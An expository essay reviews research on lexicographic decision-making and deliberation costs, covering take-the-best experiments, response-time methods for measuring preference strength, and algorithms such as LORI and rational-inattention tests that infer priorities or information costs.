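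In Lee and Cummins's experiment, people learned from feedback to judge a set of real-world items, then judged more of them without feedback in cases where the two strategies gave different answers. Each person largely kept to one strategy, but the choice of strategy varied widely between people. The combined model did better than either strategy alone on a measure that penalizes complexity.

Choices are less informative if people are inconsistent. Bergert and Nosofsky (2007) studied generalized versions of the two strategies that allow for this. In their version of take-the-best, a person checks the attributes in a random order, and the important ones tend to come first. Suppose one trip is direct and the other has a seat. If the commuter's chance of checking an attribute first is proportional to its points, she checks directness before seats, and so takes the direct trip, 57% of the time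 (4/7). Now suppose she weighs all the attributes and chooses each trip with probability proportional to the evidence for it. The evidence is 4 to 3, so she again takes the direct trip 57% of the time. The two strategies predict the same percentages for any pair of trips with yes-or-no attributes.

Response times can still distinguish the two strategies. With take-the-best, response time depends on how soon the person finds an attribute that differs. With full weighing, it depends on the total difference in evidence, and smaller differences take longer. Bergert and Nosofsky used critical pairs, for which the two strategies predict different response times. The pairs below are invented but follow the same principle.

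| Trips compared | First attribute that differs | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|
| Direct with a seat and Wi-Fi, against none of these | First | 9 |
| Direct only, against a seat only | First | 1 |
| Direct with a seat, against direct with Wi-Fi | Second | 1 |

A commuter who uses take-the-best should decide the first two pairs equally fast and take longer over the third. A commuter who weighs everything should decide the first pair quickly and take equally long over the other two.

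Bergert and Nosofsky's participants learned from feedback which features of pictured insects were signs of poison. Most of them gave weight to a single feature, and their response times did not depend on the total difference in evidence, so they appeared to be using generalized take-the-best. In *Contrasting holistic-compensatory with probabilistic heuristic strategies in multi-attribute decisions*, Atun, de Gardelle and Usher (2026) point out that this strategy and one that adds up all the evidence always agreed during training. People may have found one reliable feature and never had a reason to learn about the rest. They would then have stopped early because of what they had learned, not because they gave that feature strict priority or were trying to save effort.

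### What an early stop leaves open

Evidence that a person stops early is not enough to establish why. In the model with options X and Y, the strict-priority person and the cost-driven person can both stop at attribute 1 unless X and Y tie on it, so their response times may match as well as their choices.

Timing can help identify the person with weights of 7 and 2 if she weighs both attributes every time. She should decide quickly when both attributes favor X, which puts X ahead by 13, and slowly when they conflict, which leaves a difference of only 1. But she might instead realize that attribute 2 can never outweigh attribute 1 and stop early, like the other two people.

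Changing the time available is more informative than recording the time taken. If looking at attribute 2 is costly because time is short, a longer deadline lowers that cost, much as a free display does. The cost-driven person would then start trading off the attributes, and the strict-priority person would not. This test assumes that weighing the attributes takes more time or effort than following the most important one, but experiments show that it sometimes doesn't.

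### Whether a lexicographic rule saves effort

A rule that uses less information can be slower to apply. In *Fast or Frugal, but Not Both*, Bobadilla-Suarez and Love (2017) asked 206 people to predict which of two countries would have the higher GDP. The screen showed seven economic statistics, in a new order each time, with a checkmark, a red cross or an equals sign for each country. They told 99 people to use take-the-best and 107 to use tallying, which counts how many statistics favor each side. The two rules disagreed on every question, so each answer showed whether a person had followed instructions.

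People using take-the-best were slower than people tallying. When they had only two seconds to answer, they followed their rule much less often, whereas the deadline hardly affected the tallying group. Under time pressure, the take-the-best group's answers agreed only slightly better than chance with a rule that used only the best statistic and otherwise guessed, and they did not agree significantly with rules that used the best two or three. Take-the-best was also harder to learn. Bobadilla-Suarez and Love excluded 26% of that group for poor practice scores or too many missed deadlines, compared with 1% of the tallying group, though including everyone did not change the conclusions.

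A second experiment, with 194 people, reversed the result. The statistics always appeared in order of importance, so take-the-best users no longer had to search for the right line. Words such as "better" and "worse" replaced the colored symbols, so tallying users could no longer judge the count at a glance. Tallying was now the slower strategy, and the deadline impaired it more.

The effort that a lexicographic rule saves therefore depends on the layout. A departure board that lists trips by travel time makes choosing by time easy for the commuter. If an app shuffled the columns for every pair of trips, so that she had to search for the travel times, and she still chose by time when another rule would have been easier, saving effort would be a poor explanation. A strict priority, steep weights or a stubborn habit would be more likely. The experiment can't support such conclusions about preferences,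 because participants were told which rule to use. It also compared take-the-best with counting, which is much simpler than weighing minutes against euros.

In *Most people do not ignore salient invalid cues in memory-based decisions*, Platzer and Bröder (2012) found something similar among people who chose their own strategies. Sixty-seven students memorized what ten suspects in a fictional murder case had worn, then judged from memory which of two suspects was more likely to be guilty. Across three of the four conditions, students who used take-the-best decided faster than those who combined several clues. In the fourth, where the least reliable clues were the most eye-catching, take-the-best users were slower. Platzer and Bröder suggest that ignoring a striking clue took effort. Only five students used take-the-best in that condition, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

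### How quickly people can weigh everything

Weighing can also be faster than the usual account of deliberation costs assumes. Glöckner and Betsch (2008) showed people all the information for a decision at once and found that most of them weighed it in about 1.5 seconds. In later work, they found that an extra piece of information could speed up a decision if it agreed with the rest, which is hard to explain if people go through the attributes one by one. They argue that earlier experiments found more shortcuts under time pressure because participants had to open boxes to see each piece of information.

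Atun and colleagues tested this with numerical attributes. In Paris, 54 people each made 450 choices between job candidates with scores from 1 to 9 on three, four or five attributes. The experimenters set the weights. With three attributes, for example, intelligence might count three times as much as being easy to work with. People had three to five seconds for each choice, depending on the number of attributes, but typically took about 1.5 seconds. They chose the better candidate 84% of the time.

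When take-the-best and full weighing favored different candidates, most people more often chose the one favored by full weighing. Atun and colleagues classified 69% of participants as weighing all the attributes when there were three or four, and 63% when there were five. In a second experiment, with 63 people in another country, the shares were 51% with three attributes and 40% with four. Both experiments made weighing unusually attractive because people knew the weights, and in the first experiment they also learned after every choice whether they had picked the candidate with the higher weighted average.

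Some of those who seemed to weigh everything could have been using one attribute at a time, chosen at random in proportion to its weight. Atun and colleagues used pairs like these to check:

| Weight | Pair 1: A and B | Pair 2: A and B |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 and 2 | 6 and 4 |
| 2 | 2 and 8 | 4 and 6 |
| 1 | 2 and 6 | 2 and 2 |

Candidate A leads by a third of a point on the weighted average in both pairs, so someone who weighs every attribute should take about equally long on both. Someone who uses a single attribute should be faster on the first pair, where the gap between the candidates is large on every attribute. Among participants whose accuracy was low enough to fit the single-attribute account, gap size barely correlated with response time (0.05, 0.01 and −0.02 with three, four and five attributes). This favors the weighing account, but *Differentiating between integration and non-integration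 strategies in perceptual decision making* reports that strategies that never combine evidence can produce several of the accepted signs of combining it.

Weighing becomes harder as the number of attributes grows. In Pachur's (2022) experiments, people who weighed eight attributes instead of four took a long time and made many errors, and more people switched to a noncompensatory strategy. Atun and colleagues found a smaller shift in the same direction. When the two strategies favored different options, people chose the one favored by full weighing in 62% of choices with three attributes and 56% with five. Because the experimenters set the weights, a change in priorities probably doesn't explain either shift, and the difficulty of weighing is a better explanation.

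If people can combine three scores in 1.5 seconds, the effort of combining two numbers seems too small to explain why a commuter who sees the time and fare of two trips on a screen never trades one off against the other. However, none of these response times include the time it takes to decide what a minute is worth, because the experimenters supplied the weights, as they did in the gambles on colored balls.

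### People who follow one attribute but notice the others

If people use take-the-best because they stop early, they should be faster than people who weigh everything. In Atun and colleagues' first experiment, the two groups' typical response times differed by less than a tenth of a second, a difference that was not statistically significant. This is evidence against the stopping model as an explanation of why people use different strategies, at least when all the information is in view.

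The take-the-best group also seemed to notice the attributes they did not follow, because they were slower and less confident when those attributes favored the candidate they rejected. A small lead on the main attribute makes such conflicts more likely and could itself slow people down, but the effect remained after Atun and colleagues accounted for the size of the lead.

These people had apparently taken in the other attributes, so the effort of looking cannot explain their choices. They may have considered every attribute but given the main one too much weight, a kind of steep weighting. Or they may have decided to follow one attribute and found the others distracting, as Platzer and Bröder's students apparently did. A commuter with a strict priority might also hesitate over a large saving that she has no intention of taking. Hesitation is therefore evidence that she saw the fare, but not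 that she would ever accept a slower trip to save money.

### Telling people to deliberate

If people choose lexicographically because they don't bother to deliberate, asking them to deliberate should make the pattern rarer. Forst and Glöckner (2026), in *Intuitive and deliberate decisions can be accounted for by the same cognitive process model*, tried this online with 128 people. They asked 67 to decide intuitively and as quickly as possible, and the other 61 to take their time and reflect. Each person made 60 choices between two stocks, using predictions from four experts whose past accuracy appeared on the screen.

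People told to deliberate took an average of 9.2 seconds, compared with 5.6 seconds for those told to decide intuitively. Deliberation also raised the share of choices that matched the statistically best answer from 87% to 91%. But the mix of strategies did not differ significantly between the groups. Forst and Glöckner used choices, response times and confidence to classify 59% of all participants as users of a parallel process, in which every prediction influences both options at once until one option clearly wins. Another 28% appeared to calculate a weighted sum, and only 13% used take-the-best or an unweighted count.

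Forst and Glöckner conclude that intuition and deliberation can involve the same process. The experiment is weaker evidence about lexicographic choice, because only about 13 of the 128 participants used take-the-best. Even if deliberation had led half of the take-the-best users in one group to weigh everything, only three or four people would have switched. The table of predictions also made weighing easy for both groups, so few people may have needed a shortcut.

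An instruction to deliberate also differs from a display that removes the effort of deliberating, because it asks people to make more effort without making the task easier. A commuter who still chose the faster trip after such an instruction might have a strict priority for speed, or might have spent the extra time checking the departure times again.

### From response time to strength of preference

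Economists have also used response times to measure how strongly people prefer what they choose. Konovalov and Krajbich (2019), in *Revealed strength of preference*, note that people often decide faster when their preference is stronger. This could help in studying lexicographic choice. If someone always takes the faster trip, her choices give only a lower bound on her value of time, but her response times might show how close each choice was.

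Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2021) use response times to work out which option a person prefers when her choices vary. Suppose that on 70% of occasions the commuter finds trip A better by 1 unit of utility, and on the other 30% she finds trip B better by 5 units. She chooses A more often, but B is better on average by 0.8 units. If larger differences lead to faster choices, she will choose A slowly and B quickly, and these times can prevent an analyst from concluding that she prefers A. Echenique, Fallah and Jordan (2025) explain in *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* that this approach mainly establishes which option ranks higher. It does not estimate how much money would make up for a lost minute, which an adviser needs to know about someone who always takes the faster trip.

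Echenique and colleagues do estimate such quantities. Their main application uses the drift diffusion model, in which noisy evidence for one option over the other builds up until it reaches a threshold. Let *d* be the average rate at which the evidence builds up and *a* the threshold. Count a choice of the faster trip as 1 and a choice of the slower trip as −1. When the commuter decides, the evidence stands at *a* or −*a*, so on average it equals *a* times her average choice. It also equals *d* times her average response time, because it has been building up at that rate. Therefore

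average choice / average response time = *d*/*a*.

If *d* is proportional to the difference in utility and *a* stays the same, this ratio measures strength of preference. Suppose one trip is six minutes faster than another, and the commuter chooses it almost every time. She takes two seconds on average to choose when the faster trip costs 40 cents more and four seconds when it costs €1 more. The ratio is 1/2 in the first case and 1/4 in the second, so her gain from the faster trip must be twice as large in the first case. If six minutes are worth *m* cents to her, then *m* − 40 = 2(*m* − 100), so *m* is 160 and an hour is worth €16. Her choices alone would show only that an hour is worth at least €10.

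The method can work well when people do make trade-offs. Echenique and colleagues applied it to choices between money sooner and more money later. For each person, they used 100 choices to predict 40 others, with an average error rate of 6%. Adding response times to the analysis improved the predictions and raised the estimates of people's patience.

### When the cost of deciding varies

The estimate of €16 an hour assumes that the commuter applied the same threshold to both choices. If she thought the €1 difference deserved more care and required one and a half times as much evidence, part of the extra delay came from caution. Her gain from the faster trip would then be only a quarter smaller in the second case. This gives *m* − 100 = 0.75(*m* − 40), so *m* is 280 and her time is worth €28 an hour.

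Forst and Glöckner's results suggest how large such an error can be. Applying the ratio to their group averages gives about 0.13 for the intuitive group and 0.09 for the deliberate group. An analyst who assumed both groups had the same threshold would conclude that the deliberate group saw differences between the stocks a third smaller than the intuitive group did. In fact, both groups saw the same 60 problems, and the deliberate group chose better.

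Statistical models can allow for changes in caution, but the estimates then depend partly on the model. In *The Quality of Response Time Data Inference*, 17 teams analyzed the same 14 data sets without knowing what the experimenters had changed in each. The teams reached similar conclusions overall, though some conclusions depended on the method they chose.

A deliberation cost creates a more basic problem if it leads the commuter to skip an attribute. Suppose she ignores fares and always picks the faster trip in a second. Her response times then do not vary with the fare, so the method gives fares no weight and puts no upper limit on what a minute is worth to her. It would give the same result for someone with a strict priority for speed.

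The error can also go the other way when she does look. The commuter in the earlier example, with a deliberation cost of 20 cents, looked up fares when they could differ by €2.10 but not when they could differ by only €1.50. Suppose she looks and finds that the faster trip is also €2.10 cheaper. Her preference for it is then very strong, but the search has made this one of her slowest choices, so an analyst using this method would mistake it for a close call. Subtracting the search time would help only if the analyst knew which choices involved a search.

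*Integrating Response Time and Attention Duration in Bayesian Preference Learning* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) explicitly assumes that people decide faster when the difference in value is larger. In the model, sensitivity to that difference and baseline speed vary between people but not from one choice to the next, so it cannot represent a deliberation cost that changes between choices.

Their method also uses an eye tracker and treats the time a person spends looking at an attribute as a sign of its importance to her. They tested it on 30 people choosing mobile phone contracts. If a commuter avoids looking at fares because she finds them tedious, the method would treat her deliberation cost as a low weight on money. An app that relied on that weight would then book her expensive trips.

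## Algorithms that infer priorities and algorithms that infer costs

Like the method tested on phone contracts, algorithms built to infer priorities can mistake a deliberation cost for a preference. Other algorithms include a cost of information, but they need more data and stronger assumptions and usually return a range of answers.

### Inferring an order of priorities

*Inferring Lexicographically-Ordered Rewards from Preferences* (Hüyük, Zame and van der Schaar, 2022) presents an algorithm called LORI. It takes pairs of options, with the number of times someone preferred each option to the other, and infers reward functions *r*₁, *r*₂ and so on, in order of priority. Earlier methods, such as the one Kohli and Jedidi applied to personal computers, take the attributes as given and infer only their order, whereas LORI also infers the reward functions that the person compares.

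For each reward function, the probability that option *x* seems significantly better than option *y* is

1 / (1 + e^(−α(*r*(*x*) − *r*(*y*) − ε))).

The threshold ε is the smallest difference that counts as significant, and α measures how consistent the person is. If neither option seems significantly better on *r*₁, the comparison moves to *r*₂. With two reward functions, the probability of preferring *x* is therefore the probability that *x* wins on *r*₁, plus the probability that neither option wins on *r*₁ times the probability that *x* wins on *r*₂.

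Suppose the commuter's first reward function is travel time, with a threshold of five minutes and an α of 1 per minute. If one trip is eight minutes faster, she chooses it on time alone with 95% probability. If it is only two minutes faster, she treats the times as equal with 95% probability and compares the fares.

Hüyük and colleagues fit the model by searching for the reward functions and thresholds that make the recorded preferences most probable. They use gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that improves the fit. The search covers every order of priority, so nobody has to specify the order in advance.

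With its thresholds, LORI can represent circular choices, such as those of the commuter who compared fares only when two trips differed by less than five minutes. The circularity of her choices was evidence of a shortcut, but LORI would represent it as a priority on time with a five-minute tolerance.

### Cancer treatment and liver transplants

Hüyük and colleagues first tested LORI on a simulation of chemotherapy, which shrinks a tumor but lowers the patient's white blood cell count. The simulated clinicians' first priority is to keep the average count at five or more, and their second is to make the tumor as small as possible. The clinicians follow the best plan half the time and otherwise act at random. A simulated expert with the same priorities compared 1,000 pairs of treatments.

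LORI correctly predicted 92.4% of the expert's further preferences. T-REX, which fits a single reward function to the same data, predicted 89.1%, and a method that learned from the clinicians' treatments instead of the expert's comparisons predicted 88.1%. Hüyük and colleagues then used the inferred rewards to plan new treatments. Under the expert's model, LORI's plans were preferred to the clinicians' own 71.5% of the time, compared with 65.7% for T-REX's plans and 75.1% for the best possible plans.

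LORI had an advantage here because the expert had ordered priorities. In a second simulation, the expert traded off the two attributes, with a weight of 0.8 on the blood count and 0.2 on the tumor, and LORI predicted 96.9% of preferences and T-REX 97.0%. LORI can match T-REX because it includes T-REX's model as a special case, in which the first threshold is zero and the first reward function alone determines the preference. A good fit by LORI is therefore not evidence that an expert has ordered priorities.

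The second application used real data on liver transplants in the United States in 2019. Each time a patient received an organ, Hüyük and colleagues treated it as a preference for that patient over the others on the waiting list. The data covered 4,070 patients and 3,942 organs, which yielded 2,450,718 preferences. They described each possible match by the patient's need, based on how long the patient would survive without a transplant, and by the benefit, measured as the extra days of life the organ would bring.

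T-REX's single reward function was 0.0086 × benefit + 0.0137 × need, so about 1.6 days of benefit make up for one day of need. LORI's first reward function was almost entirely need (0.0139 × need + 0.0001 × benefit), with a threshold of 0.8944, and its second was almost entirely benefit. Hüyük and colleagues conclude that once the difference in need exceeds about 65 days (0.8944 / 0.0139 ≈ 64), no difference in benefit can outweigh it.

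Suppose one patient's need is greater by 100 days, but another would gain 1,000 more days of life. LORI's coefficients give the first patient a probability of about 60% of receiving the organ, whereas T-REX's give less than 1%. The models' predictions differ greatly when the conflict is this large, although LORI's priority for need still leaves the second patient a probability of about 40%.

The inferred order matches how the system works. The system offers organs to patients according to a score that measures only how sick they are. Clinicians then decide whether to accept an organ or wait for a better one. So LORI may have recovered the order of steps in this procedure rather than the clinicians' priorities. A clinician who cared mainly about benefit would still have to work within a system that considers need first.

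### How LORI would record a deliberation cost

LORI can attribute an ignored advantage to random error or to a higher-ranked reward function, but not to the effort of learning about it. It would therefore infer priorities even when that effort caused the lexicographic choices.

A deliberation cost could even determine the threshold. In the worked example, the cost-driven person looks at attribute 2 whenever the gap on attribute 1 is smaller than 2 − *c* steps. If attribute 1 varied continuously, LORI would probably find a threshold of about half a step at a cost of 1.5, and about one and a half steps at a cost of 0.5. An analyst might conclude from the larger threshold that the person had become more tolerant of differences on attribute 1, when only the cost of looking at attribute 2 had changed.

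Pairwise comparisons can hide indecision as well as effort. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, consider someone who believes that a runaway trolley should spare as many people as possible and also that it should spare her family. Asked to choose between 1,000 strangers and her mother, she may have no answer that she considers authoritative. If the survey forces her to answer and she always follows the same principle, her answers will look like a strict priority. In their simulations, learning algorithms lost a lot of accuracy on some measures, and a little on others, when people resolved such conflicts in ways that violated the algorithms' assumptions. Letting people say they were undecided could considerably reduce the number of questions needed.

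### Testing whether a cost of information fits

The opposite assumption, which economists call "rational inattention," is that people choose how much to learn by weighing the benefits of learning against its cost. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* describes a test for this behavior, based on a 2015 theorem by Andrew Caplin and Mark Dean.

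The agent faces an uncertain state of the world, such as the difference between two fares, and knows how likely each state is. She decides how closely to look, receives some information and acts. She aims to maximize her expected reward minus the cost of the information. The analyst sees the true state and her action many times, in at least two environments with different rewards, but does not see the information she received.

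The test consists of two sets of inequalities:

- *No improving action switches.* Take all the occasions in one environment on which she chose a certain action. No other action would have given her a higher average reward on those occasions.
- *No improving attention cycles.* Suppose she swapped her ways of looking between environments, for example by using her method for the first environment in the second and the reverse. Her total reward, before subtracting the cost of information, would not rise.

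Some combination of rewards and information cost can explain her behavior if and only if some rewards satisfy both sets of inequalities. The analyst does not have to assume a formula for the cost. The inequalities also apply to someone who gathers information piece by piece, even if the analyst can't see when she stopped, so the test doesn't need a record of clicks.

The model with options X and Y illustrates what an analyst can infer from the inequalities. Suppose X is always one step better on attribute 1, and the difference between the options on attribute 2 is equally likely to be −3, 0 or 3 steps. The analyst knows that the person's weight on attribute 2 is 2, but does not know her weight on attribute 1, *w*, or her cost of looking, *c*. In the first environment, she always takes X. In the second, both attributes count double, perhaps because she has to take the same trip two days in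 a row, and she takes Y whenever it is three steps better on attribute 2.

She gives up X in the second environment, so *w* can be at most 6. Looking is worth (6 − *w*)/3 to her in the first environment and twice that in the second. She looks only in the second, so

(6 − *w*)/3 ≤ *c* ≤ 2(6 − *w*)/3.

A weight of 3 with a cost of 1.5 satisfies this, and so does a weight of 4.5 with a cost of 0.75. The analyst is left with a set of pairs that explain the data equally well. The set excludes a strict priority on attribute 1 and a weight of 7, because under either the chooser would never take Y, whatever the stakes. If she had looked only when the stakes were low, no pair would fit, because looking is worth more when the stakes are high.

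### Which variation narrows the answer

With only one environment, the test rules out almost nothing, because some cost can explain whatever the person chose to learn. More environments help, but how much depends on how they differ.

If the analyst gradually raises the stakes on both attributes, a person with a weight of 3 and a cost of 1.5 begins to look when the stakes reach 1.5 times their original level. At that point the value of looking equals its cost, so *c* = 1.5 × (6 − *w*)/3, or 3 − *w*/2. This equation narrows the possible pairs of weight and cost from a region to a line, but raising both stakes together can't narrow them further.

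Raising the stakes on attribute 2 alone gives a different line. If attribute 2 counts *s* times as much, looking is worth (6*s* − *w*)/3. The same person begins to look when *s* reaches 1.25, which implies that *w* + 3*c* = 7.5. The two lines cross only at a weight of 3 and a cost of 1.5. For the commuter, the first experiment would vary how many days she has to take the trip she chooses, and the second would multiply all fares and leave travel times unchanged.

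This calculation requires the analyst to know how the rewards in the different environments are related, whereas the theorem allows each environment to have its own reward function. In both, the possible states, their probabilities and the cost of information stay the same while the rewards vary. If the commuter became quicker at looking up fares during the experiment, the lines would cross at the wrong point.

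The test loses much of its power when both rewards and costs are unknown, because any behaviour satisfies every inequality if the person is assumed to be indifferent between all outcomes and to have no information costs. To rule this out, the monograph suggests requiring each inequality to hold by some minimum margin. But the margin also unintentionally excludes anyone who behaves identically in two environments, since swapping her ways of looking between them changes nothing and so can't leave her strictly worse off. For example, a strict-priority person who always takes X would pass the original test, with a weight above 6 and no cost, but fail the one with a margin.

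If the analyst knows the rewards, the inequalities restrict only the cost. *Unifying Revealed Preference and Revealed Rational Inattention* (2021) states Caplin and Dean's theorem in this form, with the utility functions given and the information cost to be recovered. An experimenter who rewards participants with points comes close to knowing the rewards.

Wang obtains a single answer for both payoffs and costs by making stronger assumptions. The cost must be proportional to Shannon information, a standard measure of how much a signal reduces uncertainty, and people must know the true distribution of their own tastes before they learn anything. The estimated costs for Amazon Mechanical Turk at least fit what we would expect of information costs, since they are lowest, and close to zero, for tasks whose descriptions specify both what workers must do and how much work is involved. Halving the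 cost would more than triple the average probability of taking a task, to 8.90%. Wang also cites laboratory experiments by Dean and Nathaniel Neligh in which participants' choices were broadly consistent with optimal learning, a result that doesn't depend on a particular formula for the cost of learning.

### Learning the planner from data

Both kinds of algorithm assume a certain kind of planner. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) instead tried to learn the planner from behavior, using a neural network that takes a reward function and a map and returns a plan.

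The no-free-lunch theorem rules this out without further assumptions, so they made two. One was that a person plans the same way in similar environments. The other was either that the person is close to optimal or that the observer knows the person's rewards in some tasks. They acknowledge that the first assumption is strong, because people may have special rules of thumb for different tasks.

Shah and colleagues tested the idea on simulated agents in 14-by-14 grids, where seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Some agents planned perfectly, while others were short-sighted, tempted by nearby rewards, or too confident or too cautious about the risk of slipping. Half of the agents also acted with random noise. After inferring an agent's rewards, the researchers calculated how much of the maximum reward someone could obtain by planning optimally for the inferred rewards.

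| What the algorithm assumed about the planner | Average share of maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Always optimal | 67.0% |
| Noisy, but better actions are more likely | 79.7% |
| Learned from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learned together with the rewards, starting from an optimal planner | 86.4% |
| Learned together with the rewards, with no such start | 2.6% |

The last row shows what the assumption of near-optimality contributed, and that a network can predict behavior well without learning useful rewards. For an agent that planned perfectly, the network that did not start from an optimal planner predicted 72% of the agent's moves on new maps, compared with 64% for the network that did. The first network had learned a planner and rewards that fitted the behavior together, but the rewards were almost useless on their own.

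Learning the planner also reduced the reward obtained for the same agent, from 98.1% of the maximum with an exact formula for optimal planning to 86.9% with a planner learned from tasks with known rewards. But the exact formula led to only 8.7% for an agent that was noisy but otherwise rational. Shah and colleagues concluded in 2019 that the gain from learning biases was smaller than the loss from using an approximate planner, and recommended combining learning with existing knowledge of human biases.

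Later work has mostly done this by describing the planner with a few parameters. Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, assume that people search for good actions by a known method but stop after a limited number of steps. Their method infers this limit, the budget, together with the person's goals. In their example, an agent in a maze goes to an orange star when both an orange and a blue star are easy to reach. When the walls make the orange star harder to find, though no farther away, the agent goes to the blue one. The rewards and distances are the same, so the different choice suggests that the agent's search is limited.

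In a test with simulated agents that looked between 1 and 20 steps ahead, the algorithm recovered the budgets almost perfectly and predicted 44% of moves, compared with 20% for a model that explained mistakes as random noise. These agents used the same search method that the algorithm assumed. On real data from chess games and a game about describing colors, the algorithm matched or outperformed the noise model, and the budgets it inferred correlated with players' skill and the difficulty of the task.

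Such an algorithm could easily include the deliberation cost from the two-attribute model, since stopping after attribute 1 is a budget of one attribute. But the budget would have to vary from choice to choice, because the cost-driven person looks at attribute 2 when the options tie on attribute 1. A fixed budget of one attribute would predict that she chooses between tied options without looking at attribute 2.

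Other researchers hold the goal fixed and add evidence about effort. *Reading Cognition as Decisions Unfold in Words* (Kang, Han and colleagues, 2026) analyzed how 400 older adults said they would walk through a supermarket and buy ingredients. Its model infers one number from each person's choice of route and four from the length of speech, the number of turns in the conversation and the pauses. In partly simulated data, the model distinguished people whose overall route and speech statistics were matched. A similar model might detect that one commuter hesitates over fares and another doesn't, but it could not infer what either wants, because it takes the goal as given.

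### Choosing environments that reveal limits

A limit on planning that is visible in one environment can be completely hidden in another. In *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design*, Dubey, Rubavicius and colleagues (2026) choose environments by their expected information gain, which is how much, on average, an experiment should reduce uncertainty about a person's limits. An analyst can calculate this before collecting any data by simulating people with different limits.

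The task was a version of Mouselab in which the participant chooses a path through a branching tree. Each point on the tree hides a reward of −4, −2, 2 or 4, and revealing it costs 1. The simulated participants planned one, two or three steps ahead and remembered either the last two or the last five rewards they had revealed.

With memory fixed at two rewards, an observer's best guess about how far ahead the participants planned was right 33% of the time for a tree two levels deep, the same as a random guess among the three possibilities. Trees five and six levels deep were the most informative, with best guesses right 69% and 72% of the time. When the observer had to infer both planning depth and memory, the five-level tree was the best of the four candidates, with best guesses right 88% of the time, compared with 17% by chance.

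Simulating every experiment many times is slow, so Dubey and colleagues trained a neural network to estimate the information gain directly. It ranked the trees in the same order as the full calculation, although its estimates about individual participants were less accurate. In this small set of trees, choosing the largest tree that they tested for both limits did just as well. However, a smaller, three-level tree gave the most information per click for four of the six combinations of planning depth and memory.

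All of these participants were simulated, and the observer knew their rewards and the cost of a click. The experiment therefore shows only how to distinguish one planning limit from another, but the method can be extended to distinguish a limit from a preference. Suppose an observer thinks that a person is equally likely to have a strict priority, weights of 7 and 2 without a cost, or weights of 3 and 2 with a cost of 1.5. The original choices between X and Y have an expected information gain of zero, like the two-level tree. Displaying attribute 2 at no cost separates the cost-driven person from the other two, which provides 0.92 bits. Then widening the attribute's range while it is still displayed separates the other two and brings the total to 1.58 bits, which is all of the initial uncertainty.

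The result depends on which explanations the observer considers. If the observer considered only different strict priorities, the free display would have an expected information gain of zero, and the method would never recommend it.

### The same choices through both kinds of algorithm

The table shows what an analyst can conclude under different assumptions, given only the lexicographic choices for all nine ways X and Y can compare. The weight on attribute 2 is 2 throughout.

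| Assumption | Conclusion from the choices | Advice when the attributes conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered priorities and no cost, as in LORI | Attribute 1 comes first | The option better on attribute 1 |
| One weighted sum and no cost | The weight on attribute 1 is above 6 | The option better on attribute 1 |
| Costly information, with the cost known to be 1.5 | The weight on attribute 1 is at least 1.5 | Depends on whether the weight is above 6 |
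| Costly information, with the weight on attribute 1 known to be 3 | The cost is between 1 and 2 | The option better on attribute 2 |

LORI gives definite advice because its model leaves out costly deliberation, and the advice is wrong if that is what explains the choices. The cost-driven person's true weights are 3 and 2, but a first reward function with those weights would predict that she gives up one step on attribute 1 for three steps on attribute 2, which she never does. LORI would therefore reject her true weights, however many of her choices it had. An algorithm that includes a cost can keep those weights as a possibility, but it can recommend them only if the analyst supplies the cost or the weights from another source, or observes her in other environments.

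Applying LORI before and after a free display of attribute 2 would reveal the problem. Once attribute 2 is on display, the cost-driven person follows it whenever the options differ on it, and uses attribute 1 only to break ties. LORI would then infer that attribute 2 comes first, as if her priorities had reversed. If the analyst combined the two sets of choices, LORI would have to treat many of them as random errors. A model with costs explains both sets with the same tastes. Caplin and Dean's test does not cover this comparison, because the display changes the cost but not the rewards. Wang's method does use this kind of variation.

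If the person with weights of 3 and 2 stops at attribute 1 out of habit, even when attribute 2 is on display, neither approach would detect the habit. LORI would find the same priority with and without the display, and an analyst who assumed that the display removed the cost of looking would conclude that the person's weight on attribute 1 was above 6.
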